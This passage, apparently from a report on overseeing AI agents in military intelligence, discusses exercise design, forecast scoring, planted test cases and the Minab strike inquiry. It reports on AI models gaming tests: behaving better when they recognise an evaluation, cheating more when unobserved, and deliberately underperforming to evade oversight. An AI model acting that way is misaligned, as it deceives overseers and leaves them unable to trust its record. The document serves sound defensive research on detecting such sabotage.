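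Restarting was reasonable for training, but it made the final result worthless as a measurement. If an AI agent had been advising Blue, it would have scored terribly before the restart and excellently afterwards, even though the agent hadn't changed. The first result was also weak evidence, because it came from a single run and the simulation's rules determined how many missiles got through. To measure an agent, the organisers should write down the limits on the enemy player beforehand and score each run only up to the point where a controller intervenes. The enemy player should not work for the agent's supplier. A unit needs some runs with a scripted enemy, which are easier to compare, and some with a free one, which is more likely to find weaknesses.

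The score should cover the agent's own output, because whether Blue wins depends on commanders, luck and the rules. For an agent that ranks reports, the organisers can count how many of the important ones it put in the top forty. They can also separate the cases in which Red planted false reports from the rest, which an overseer in a real war can seldom do.

Organisers should add new scenarios before they repeat existing ones. An agent that misreads a scenario once will tend to misread it again, so repeated runs add little. Suppose the organisers can do 400 runs, and that results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. Running 20 scenarios 20 times each gives about as much information as 38 independent cases, and no number of extra repetitions would raise that above 40. With 38 cases, they could detect a drop of about 17 points from a baseline of 80 percent. With 400 different scenarios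 run once each, they could detect a drop of about five points.

### When an exercise score is a valid proxy

An exercise score is a proxy for real results, and doctors have long experience with proxies that mislead. They often rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as blood pressure, instead of waiting for an outcome such as survival.

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs in about 1,500 patients whose extra beats one of them had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who stayed on their drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who switched to a placebo. The drugs reduced the extra beats but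 could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

A valid proxy therefore has to change when real performance changes, and for the same reasons. The extra beats were a fair guide to risk among untreated patients, but the drugs changed them without improving survival. An exercise score can fail in the same way. Suppose a targeting agent earns a point for every enemy vehicle destroyed and the game doesn't count civilian casualties. Its developers could raise the score by making it propose riskier strikes, but its real performance would get worse. The Mark 14 torpedo's peacetime trials failed in a cruder way, because they didn't test the warhead or exploder at all.

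In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. Two groups of patients with the same surrogate values should go on to have the same outcomes, whichever treatment they received. By this criterion, two AI agents that both score 85 percent in an exercise should do equally well in real work. If one then gets 80 percent of real cases right and the other 65 percent, the exercise failed to measure something that affects real performance.

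An agent that works honestly in exercises and sabotages real work violates this criterion by definition. Even if a unit confirmed for years that its exercise scores predict the results of honest agents, the scores would not identify a saboteur. An overseer therefore has to validate an exercise separately for each use, because it may measure ability well but reliability in real operations poorly.

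Validation requires real results for several agents or versions, and these results arrive late and in small numbers. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommends that testers revise their metrics as they learn. Revising metrics conflicts with the need to fix a scoring rule in advance. A reasonable compromise is to change the rule only between exercises and rescore the stored runs under the new rule, so that old and new agents remain comparable.

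### An algorithm that was confidently wrong

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well at finding one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at a slant. When it had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident in its answers, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data.

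If the Air Force had put the program into service after the first set of images, its results would have dropped sharply for no visible reason, and an overseer might have suspected sabotage when the cause was a change in viewing angle. An agent's stated confidence is also a bad proxy outcome, since in this case it was wrong by 65 percentage points.

Such gaps are hard to close in military work. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians, but armed forces have few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from unusual angles. Gradual changes, such as dirt on a sensor or a software update, can also degrade a system, and AI models cannot reliably detect when their inputs differ from their training data, as the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) points out. Exercise results are therefore a guide only to performance in the conditions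 tested. The organisers should list those conditions beside the score, so that an overseer can later check whether a bad result occurred under them.

### Agents that recognise a test

AI developers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its exercise score is an upper bound on how far an overseer should trust it. A score of 85 percent would mean it gets at most 85 percent of comparable real cases right, and perhaps far fewer.

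The newest figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document about the model's tests and risks. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. An overseer would need both to correct an exercise score.

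Earlier figures came from other methods, so they do not form a single trend. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview reported that in about 29 percent of transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Clear awareness appeared in 7.6 percent of individual conversation turns, and in about six out of seven of those, the model's output did not reveal it. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

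CNAS reports that in some 2025 tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, up from less than 10 percent for Sonnet 4. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour, according to a passage Willison (2025) quotes. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

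A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to an overseer only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved more, so some of its good conduct in tests had depended on recognising that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at one task, but in 7 percent when the instructions said openly that the task was a test of behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The Fable results come from a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

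OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the rate in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

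These findings weaken the idea that an exercise score is a simple upper bound on real performance. The bound holds only if the agent understands the exercise and tries at least as hard in it as in real work. A confused agent may do better in real work, and an agent that hides its abilities from testers will also score below its best. Assuming the bound holds is still safer for an overseer deciding how much to trust a good score, because overestimating real performance is more dangerous than underestimating it.

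A unit with some real results can estimate the gap between its own agent's performance in exercises and in real use. If the agent gets 85 percent of 240 exercise cases right and 78 percent of 240 similar real cases, the measured gap is seven points, but because of chance the true gap could plausibly be from about zero to 14. The real cases may also have been harder, which the unit can check by giving both sets to an independent model. If that model does equally well on each, difficulty is a less likely explanation, and the overseer has reason to investigate the agent's conduct.

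### What US test rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main rules for operational tests of military AI. Testers must keep a set of test cases that the developers never see and that does not overlap with the training data. They must also assess the system together with its human users, include attacks such as poisoned data, and continue testing after the system enters service. However, the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, including agents built on large language models, until test procedures for them mature. The department's operational test office (DOT&E) said in March 2026 that it would overhaul test policy and manuals.

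Other rules and guidance cover parts of the problem. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, recommends involving testers early and writing requirements they can check. For autonomous weapons, a 2023 directive requires DOT&E to evaluate whether testing was rigorous and realistic, including against "potential adversary action".

Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, and an assessment of all major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if, among other conditions, at least 500 people in the department use it each year, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). An agent used by a small warning desk might therefore not qualify, even if its errors were serious. The same law requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI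 systems work and to set testing standards based on risk, according to Lawfare.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a proposal that would make the Pentagon update its policy on AI that influences the use of force. The update would include testing in proportion to risk and quick retesting after a system changes. Another part of the proposal aims to get new models onto the department's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time for exercises. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October 2026 the House had passed its bill and a Senate committee had approved its own version.

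None of these requirements explicitly covers deliberate underperformance, but some could include it, since the team that writes the new framework may add any element it considers appropriate. Keeping test cases from developers also helps because it stops a supplier from tuning a model to the answers, though the model could still recognise that it is being tested.

DOT&E also has far fewer people than two years ago. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered cuts, and the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), also citing GAO's review, gives the starting number as 126. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but its staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside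 their expertise, or both. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster route to the field, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). With so few people, the office is unlikely to run new exercises each time a unit changes its model, so units will probably have to run their own.

### Finding gross faults and setting a baseline

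Exercises are good at exposing large failures quickly. Suppose testers expect a target recognition program to be right 90 percent of the time, but its true rate under new conditions is 25 percent. In ten trials, it will get five or fewer right about 98 percent of the time, while a program that really was 90 percent accurate would do that badly less than 0.2 percent of the time. Testers could settle the question in a morning on a range, without risk to anyone and without waiting for a war.

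Exercises also supply the baseline that other methods need. The hypothetical unit would need more than three and a half years of real work to produce the 860 baseline cases required to detect a five-point drop, and it replaces its models much sooner. If the unit has an archive of 860 old cases, a new version can work through them before it enters service. The comparison is valid only if the old cases are about as hard as the new ones and staff edit the agent's answers in both sets or in neither.

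Evaluation awareness can help when exercise results are the baseline for judging real work, because an agent that tries harder in a test gives the overseer a better measure of what it can do. The comparison can miss sabotage if the agent underperforms in the exercise too. The unit can guard against this by running an earlier version and an independent model on the same cases. If a newer and supposedly more capable version does worse than its predecessor, somebody should find out why before it enters service.

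Organisers can also use an exercise to test the overseer. The National Academies recommend a similar test for hidden flaws that an adversary has planted in a model and can trigger later. Because testers cannot try every possible trigger, they should simulate an attack and check whether the monitoring system detects the fall in performance. To test for sabotage, organisers could run 20 rounds and, in ten of them, secretly replace the agent with a copy told to underperform. If the overseer catches seven of the ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 35 to 93 percent. Any alarms in the ten honest rounds give a rough false-alarm rate. The measured detection rate is probably optimistic, because a copy told to underperform may be easier to catch than an agent that does so on its own initiative.

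## Scoring past judgments and reviewing past operations

An overseer who wants evidence about an agent's real work has to review its past judgments and operations once their outcomes are known, because exercises show only what the agent does with invented cases. An agency can score a large number of judgments and look for a pattern. This can show that the agent's work has got worse, but seldom why. The agency can also investigate one event in detail, which may explain a single failure without showing how common such failures are.

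### What a Canadian unit's forecasts scored

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied reports that fifteen analysts wrote from March 2005 to December 2011 for the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The reports contained 3,881 judgments. About a quarter explained something that had already happened, and 15 percent were conditional forecasts (if X happens, Y is likely to follow). The other 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, for example that neither of two countries was likely to decide on war in the next six months.

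In the internal versions of the reports, the analysts gave most of these forecasts a number from 0 to 10, where 9 meant a 90 percent chance. About 16 percent got no number because they used words such as "could" or "might". Two experts from outside the division then decided whether each event had happened. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 percent of them. About 20 percent of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. After Mandel and Barnes removed those and 48 others, 1,514 remained, or 39 percent of all the judgments in the reports, which is close to the 40 percent assumed for the hypothetical unit.

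The analysts were right 94 percent of the time, counting them as right if they rated an event above 50 percent and it happened, or rated it at 50 percent or lower and it didn't. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that the analysts gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. The analysts scored 0.940, while guessing would give 0.5.

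Unlike either of these figures, the Brier score penalises a confident mistake more than a cautious one. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an agent gives a 90 percent chance that a ceasefire will last until June, a 20 percent chance that a minister will resign by then, and a 60 percent chance that a border crossing will reopen. The ceasefire lasts, the minister resigns and the crossing stays closed. The three scores are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.6² = 0.36, and their mean is 0.34. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25.

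Lower Brier scores are better, and an agent can also expect its lowest score when it reports the probability it believes. If it believes that an event has a 70 percent chance, it can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70 percent, 0.25 by reporting 50 percent and 0.30 by reporting 100 percent.

The Canadian analysts' mean score was 0.074. Someone who knew only how often events in this set happened, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240. This comparison is needed because some questions are easier to predict than others. The best expected score is 0.25 for coin tosses and about 0.07 for whether the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace. An agent's score can therefore change just because its customers start asking different questions.

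Most of the 0.074 arose because the analysts had not fully distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Only about 0.016 came from probabilities that didn't match how often the events happened, mainly because the analysts were too cautious. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts bolder, for instance by changing every 75 percent to 90 and every 25 percent to 10, the typical gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The analysts were more cautious on questions that mattered more to policy makers, but they distinguished likely from unlikely events about as well on those questions as on less important ones. An overseer should therefore not treat greater hedging by an AI agent when the stakes are high as a sign of sabotage in itself, since honest people do the same. It would be more worrying if the agent became worse at distinguishing likely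 events from unlikely ones.

The forecasts that Mandel and Barnes left out might have been worse than the rest. To check, they gave the ambiguous outcomes values of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, which raised the mean score to 0.090. When they treated the forecasts without numbers as 50 percent, the mean score was 0.097. Both are still good scores, but the check is mild, because no forecast can be more than 0.5 away from an outcome valued at 0.5, so such a case can never count as a serious error. Anyone scoring an AI agent should also track the share of its forecasts that nobody can score, and find out why if that share rises.

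A later Canadian review, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), covers about a decade of this research and again finds high accuracy and too much caution, whether or not the analysts used numbers. But accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own interpretation of words such as "likely".

### The argument over whether to keep score

Sherman Kent, who chaired the US Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, thought the question of its estimates' accuracy was "almost impossible to answer". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) quote that remark and argue against it in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. They wrote that US intelligence agencies had never systematically measured the accuracy of their estimates.

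Friedman and Zeckhauser accept the common objection that a single forecast of 70 percent is never simply right or wrong, but they argue that this isn't true of a hundred forecasts, just as a poker player who misjudges the odds may win a hand but will lose over time. They also argue that forecasts can be scored even if every intelligence question is unique, because the purpose is to measure the analysts rather than the events, and analysts' judgment matters because past frequencies can't supply the answer. If analysts refuse to use numbers, an agency can assign a value to each word they use for probability, such as 65 percent for "likely".

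An intelligence official, Abbot Smith, once estimated that scoring nearly 20 years of national estimates would mean reviewing at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that four people who each scored one judgment a day could keep up with that rate. At 250 working days a year it would take five people, which would still cost an intelligence agency very little.

Friedman and Zeckhauser expect that with scoring, an analyst who got one important case wrong could point to a good record on the rest, and managers could find out whether their lengthy reviews of drafts improve accuracy. An AI agent's record could likewise protect it from unfair suspicion after one disaster. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that nobody can verify some judgments, such as those about a leader's state of mind, and that they can't say how many US estimates are precise enough to score.

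The Canadian results are a strong answer to Kent, at least for political and security forecasts of up to about a year. They also show that scoring requires a probability for each forecast, a clearly defined event, a deadline, and independent people to check what happened. Most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to Mandel and Irwin, and it is unclear whether any agency scores judgments drafted by AI. AI does remove one obstacle. Many analysts dislike giving numbers, but a unit can instruct an AI agent to attach a probability and a deadline to every forecast.

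If nobody asks for probabilities when a report is written, people have to infer them later, and a dispute over a US study shows how unreliable this can be. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner compared ordinary intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which analysts on a classified network traded on whether events would happen. Five other analysts read the reports and estimated the probability that each one implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than these estimates.

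Mandel (2019) objected in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* that the five readers had forecast each question themselves just before they read the report, so they had probably mixed their own opinions into their readings. The market's mean Brier score was 0.188 and the readers' own forecasts scored 0.194, so five individuals had done about as well as the market. The reports, as the readers interpreted them, scored 0.252. The traders could also choose which questions to answer and when to update, which analysts writing reports usually can't.

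Some of Mandel's evidence has another possible explanation. The readers' own forecasts correlated with their readings of the reports at 0.52, but a well-informed reader and a well-informed report should agree fairly often. Accurate forecasters among the five also produced more accurate readings, but they didn't all handle the same questions, and a reader with hard questions would do badly at both forecasting and reading. Mandel's conclusion that the study can't show which method is better still seems right. When an overseer scores an agent that writes "likely", the score will depend partly on who converts the word into a number.

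### How long a fall in the score would take to detect

Suppose an AI agent takes over all of the Canadian division's forecasting, and the overseer wants to know if its mean Brier score worsens by 0.02, from 0.074 to 0.094. One extra confident mistake in every 40 forecasts would have this effect, if each mistake means giving a 90 percent chance to something that doesn't happen instead of to something that does. If the scores of individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.15, the overseer needs about 350 resolved forecasts to detect the change with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. The division produced about 18 scorable forecasts a month, so making that many would take about 19 months, and the last outcomes could arrive up to a year later.

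The figure of 0.15 is an assumption, and it may be too low. In the US data that Mandel analysed, the standard deviation was about 0.20 for the market and 0.27 for the reports. A standard deviation of 0.20 would raise the number of forecasts the overseer needs to about 620, which would take almost three years. At 0.27, the overseer would need about 1,130 forecasts and more than five years.

Even the 19 months depends on one agent doing the work of 15 people. An agent that replaced a single analyst would produce little more than one scorable forecast a month and would take over 20 years to produce as many. The unit could speed this up by having the agent answer a hundred extra questions a month about real events in the near future. But these forecasts would be a proxy outcome, and an agent that answers them well might still do poor work on the reports that policy makers read.

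### Questions nobody asked and reports nobody saw

A forecast score covers only the forecasts an agent makes. The ranking agent from the opening example makes none, and its harm comes from what the analysts never read. An agent that drafts assessments can do similar harm by leaving out a possibility. The quarter of the Canadian judgments that explained past events also received no score, although a wrong explanation of why a militia attacked can mislead a government as much as a wrong forecast.

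To find omissions, reviewers have to start from the events and work back. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a database of past estimates would show whether an agency had considered an event before it happened, even if only as unlikely. Suppose people outside a unit list 25 important developments from the past year, and the unit's agent had received relevant reports on 15 of them but had raised only five as possibilities. If an independent model with the same inputs raises 12 of the 15, the agent's omissions are hard to blame on poor information.

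A list of only things that happened would favour a model that raises alarms about everything. Reviewers should therefore add developments that seemed plausible at the time but never occurred, and count how many of those each model raised. They should also use an independent model whose training ended before the events, so that its training data doesn't include the outcomes.

### The strike on a school in Minab

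On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total at no more than 168. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died. There is no public evidence that any person or AI system sabotaged the targeting, but the case shows how slowly the cause of a bad result can emerge, even under intense scrutiny.

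Responsibility became fairly clear within days. The US military knew when the news broke that it had carried out strikes nearby, and it had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that analysts finished the first two of the three stages of battle damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. By March 5, Reuters had learned that an initial military inquiry also pointed to US responsibility, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The military then opened a formal investigation, which an official expected to take months (Michigan Public, 2026).

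The reasons for the mistake took longer to emerge, and most of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed officials. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images show that a wall appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). An American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before The Philadelphia Inquirer's July 2026 account, but the people who prepared targets did not know this. Cohen's sources add that senior commanders, in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war, bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date.

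An officer from outside US Central Command, which was running the war, submitted findings to the command in April. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which the DIA usually reviews all available intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the formal investigation was supposed to replace the third stage, and that the findings needed further study because the failures went back years.

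In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the missile had been aimed at the school building. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Old intelligence could still explain the strike, since people who believed the building was part of the base would have aimed at it.

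The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own findings. In October it was planning to withhold them until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). In June President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us", but in July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it. By contrast, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

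### What is disputed about AI's role in Minab

Officials investigated whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but did not create targets directly. Central Command would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a part, because the investigation was still open.

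*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed human analysts in March. They said the analysts had overlooked changes in the satellite images and had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of a system asked to look for schools, but one that relied on the old database would have repeated the database's error.

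These accounts date from the first weeks of the inquiry. They make human error the better-supported explanation for the wrong entry in the database, but they don't establish what every piece of software did with it afterwards. To settle that, the Pentagon would have to disclose which tools handled the target and what each one produced.

### What the inquiry means for an overseer of AI

If an AI agent had compiled the target file, the overseer would first need to find out whether the agent could have retrieved the analyst's old note about the school. If the agent had retrieved the note and left it out, the overseer would also need to know whether it often left out such notes. Both questions require access to the evidence, but in this inquiry Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had said in interviews. An agency should decide in advance that the staff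 who oversee its AI will receive such findings promptly, even while others are still deciding whom to blame.

Political pressure can also determine which results become known. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat after Minab. If leaders avoid reviews that might embarrass them, the worst results will reach the overseer last, and an agent's record will look better than it should.

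### Judging a decision after the result is known

People who review a disaster already know how it ended, so they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. This is called hindsight bias. To someone who knows that the building in Minab was a school, the new wall and separate entrance in the satellite images look like obvious clues. An analyst with thousands of sites to check might not have seen them as significant.

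Reviewers can reduce this bias by testing how visible the clues were. For a less famous case, they could mix the original file with 19 similar ones and give all 20 to ten analysts who don't know the outcomes. If nine of the analysts notice the problem, an agent that missed it did unusually badly, but if only two notice it, the agent's mistake was ordinary. Hindsight also can't have shaped evidence that people recorded before the event, such as the note about the school and the warnings about old data in the missile case.

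Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker knew. Suppose a commander approves two strikes despite identical warnings that the intelligence is five years old. One missile hits an ammunition depot and the other hits a clinic. Both decisions were equally careless, but probably only the second will lead to an inquiry. If an armed force investigates its AI agents only after disasters, it will suspect honest agents that were unlucky and overlook bad work that happened to do no harm.

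The remedy is to review some successes too, preferably without telling the reviewers which cases are which. Suppose an agent left an important note out of the file behind a failed strike, and the reviewers also examine 20 files from strikes that went well. If they find similar omissions in eight, the agent is careless in general. If they find none, the omission in the failed case is more suspicious, though the agent could still be leaving out such notes in up to about 14 percent of its files. The CIA's early search for the cause of the Ames losses lacked such a comparison.

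### Checking the method instead of the result

An agency can review how work was done without waiting for outcomes. US intelligence agencies have done this since 2007 under the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). As Friedman and Zeckhauser describe it, the directive requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of politics and drawn from all available sources. Analysts must also describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty, separate facts from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue logically. An office under the Director of National Intelligence checks reports against these standards.

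Such a review can cover every report, including the majority whose outcomes nobody will ever learn, and it can take place the same day. It also largely avoids hindsight and outcome bias, because the reviewers don't yet know what will happen. Its weakness is that analysts could follow the standards very well and still be wrong, as Friedman and Zeckhauser note. They add that an agency can test whether following the standards improves accuracy only if it measures accuracy separately. The directive lists accuracy among its standards, but they think this confuses good method with accurate results.

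This weakness is greater with AI agents. A human analyst who describes the sources carefully and sets out the alternatives has probably had to think about them, but a language model can write the same paragraphs whether or not its conclusion is its best one. The ranking agent's explanations would have passed such a review on almost any day of the year. The CIA's plan to have AI compare drafts with the agency's standards is therefore useful for catching careless writing but provides little protection against an agent that deliberately underperforms.

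The requirement to use all available sources is more useful, because reviewers can check the agent's log to see whether it complied. They could pick 50 drafts at random each month, have an analyst search the same databases independently, and list any important report that the agent retrieved but did not use, or never looked for. This takes far more work than reading the draft, but it can expose an omission before anyone acts on the draft.

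## Planting test cases with known answers in live work

Checking an agent's real work means either waiting for outcomes or paying an analyst to repeat the search. An overseer can avoid both by adding cases with known answers, called seeded test cases or planted cases, to the agent's ordinary workload without marking them as tests. If two of the 200 reports that reach the ranking agent one morning are old ones now known to be important, the overseer can see the same day where the agent ranked them.

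Airports and forensic laboratories have long planted test cases in the work of their human staff, and their records show what these cases can measure and how they go wrong.

### Fake weapons in real bags

At many airports, the X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. This is called threat image projection. When the security officer flags a suspected weapon, the machine immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image. The machine also reports any fake the officer missed. The European Union requires extra training for officers who find less than a set share of the fakes.

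In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million fake threat images that 728 officers at one European airport saw from July 2015 to June 2019. The machines added a fake to 2.9 percent of bags, and other airports use rates of 1 to 4 percent. The two types of machine each had a library of about 1,000 images, with four views of every item, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year.

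The study measured how many fakes it takes to tell good officers from poor ones, using reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that comes from skill rather than luck. In the first half-year, 93 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), so reaching 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images, or 357. By the last half-year, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any officer saw. The average hit rate had climbed to around 90 percent by then, which left little room for officers' scores to differ. Officers may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the stored images, but it was not possible to tell which from the data.

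The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. Officers found the item in 79 percent of these 1,184 covert tests. An officer whose hit rate on fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test, so results on fakes do help predict results on real items. But officers found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who finds 90 percent of fakes will find 90 percent of actual threats. An earlier study they cite found a correlation of only 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

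One likely reason for the gap is that many of the fake images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 officers rate 600 of the images, with at least 12 officers rating each one. The officers judged that 24 percent had a visible flaw, such as a weapon seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 percent showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34 percent had at least one of these faults. The rate was 65 percent for weapons added to loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent for those added to a bag.

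A machine can instead show a complete, pre-recorded picture of a bag containing a weapon. Staff can check these pictures beforehand and discard the unconvincing ones. They can also include pictures of harmless bags to measure how often an officer raises a false alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that scores were reliable for checked baggage, where the machines used complete pictures, but not for cabin baggage, where they added images of weapons to pictures of passengers' own bags. The cabin images were also easier, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

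Planting test cases can also change the performance they are meant to measure. People are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear, and frequent planted targets may keep them alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes four experiments on whether planted targets help people find rare real ones. If they do, an airport security officer's score on planted targets may overstate how well the officer would do without them. An AI agent that starts each task afresh shouldn't be affected, but one that keeps notes from earlier tasks could be.

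### Blind samples in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center examines blood, drugs, fingerprints, guns and other evidence, mostly for the city's police. Accredited laboratories have to test their analysts regularly, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. In a 1977 study, American laboratories made more errors on test samples disguised as routine work than on open tests. Since 2015, the Houston center has therefore added disguised tests to its ordinary casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the program.

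A quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, makes the samples. It invents a suspect, obtains a police case number and delivers the evidence to the police property room. By 2018 the target was 5 percent of each section's output, which meant about 30 drug cases and 14 blood cases a month, but only one firearms case.

Analysts completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018, and the centre rated every one satisfactory. Analysts reported recognising 51 of them as tests, or about 6 percent, a count that leaves out any they recognised but did not report. The clues included handwriting on forms that was too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using it would have held it. The centre gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses analysts' reasons for suspecting a test to improve the next samples.

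If the 901 cases are treated as one group, a perfect record excludes a failure rate above about 0.33 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the forensic biology section had completed only 16 cases, which excludes only a rate above 17 percent. The rating was also lenient. In one drug case, the analyst and the supervisor both overlooked a request to look for fingerprints. The centre added another check to its procedure but still counted no case as unsatisfactory. Some unexpected results were caused by mistakes in preparing the tests. In one case, an analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine because the quality division had contaminated it.

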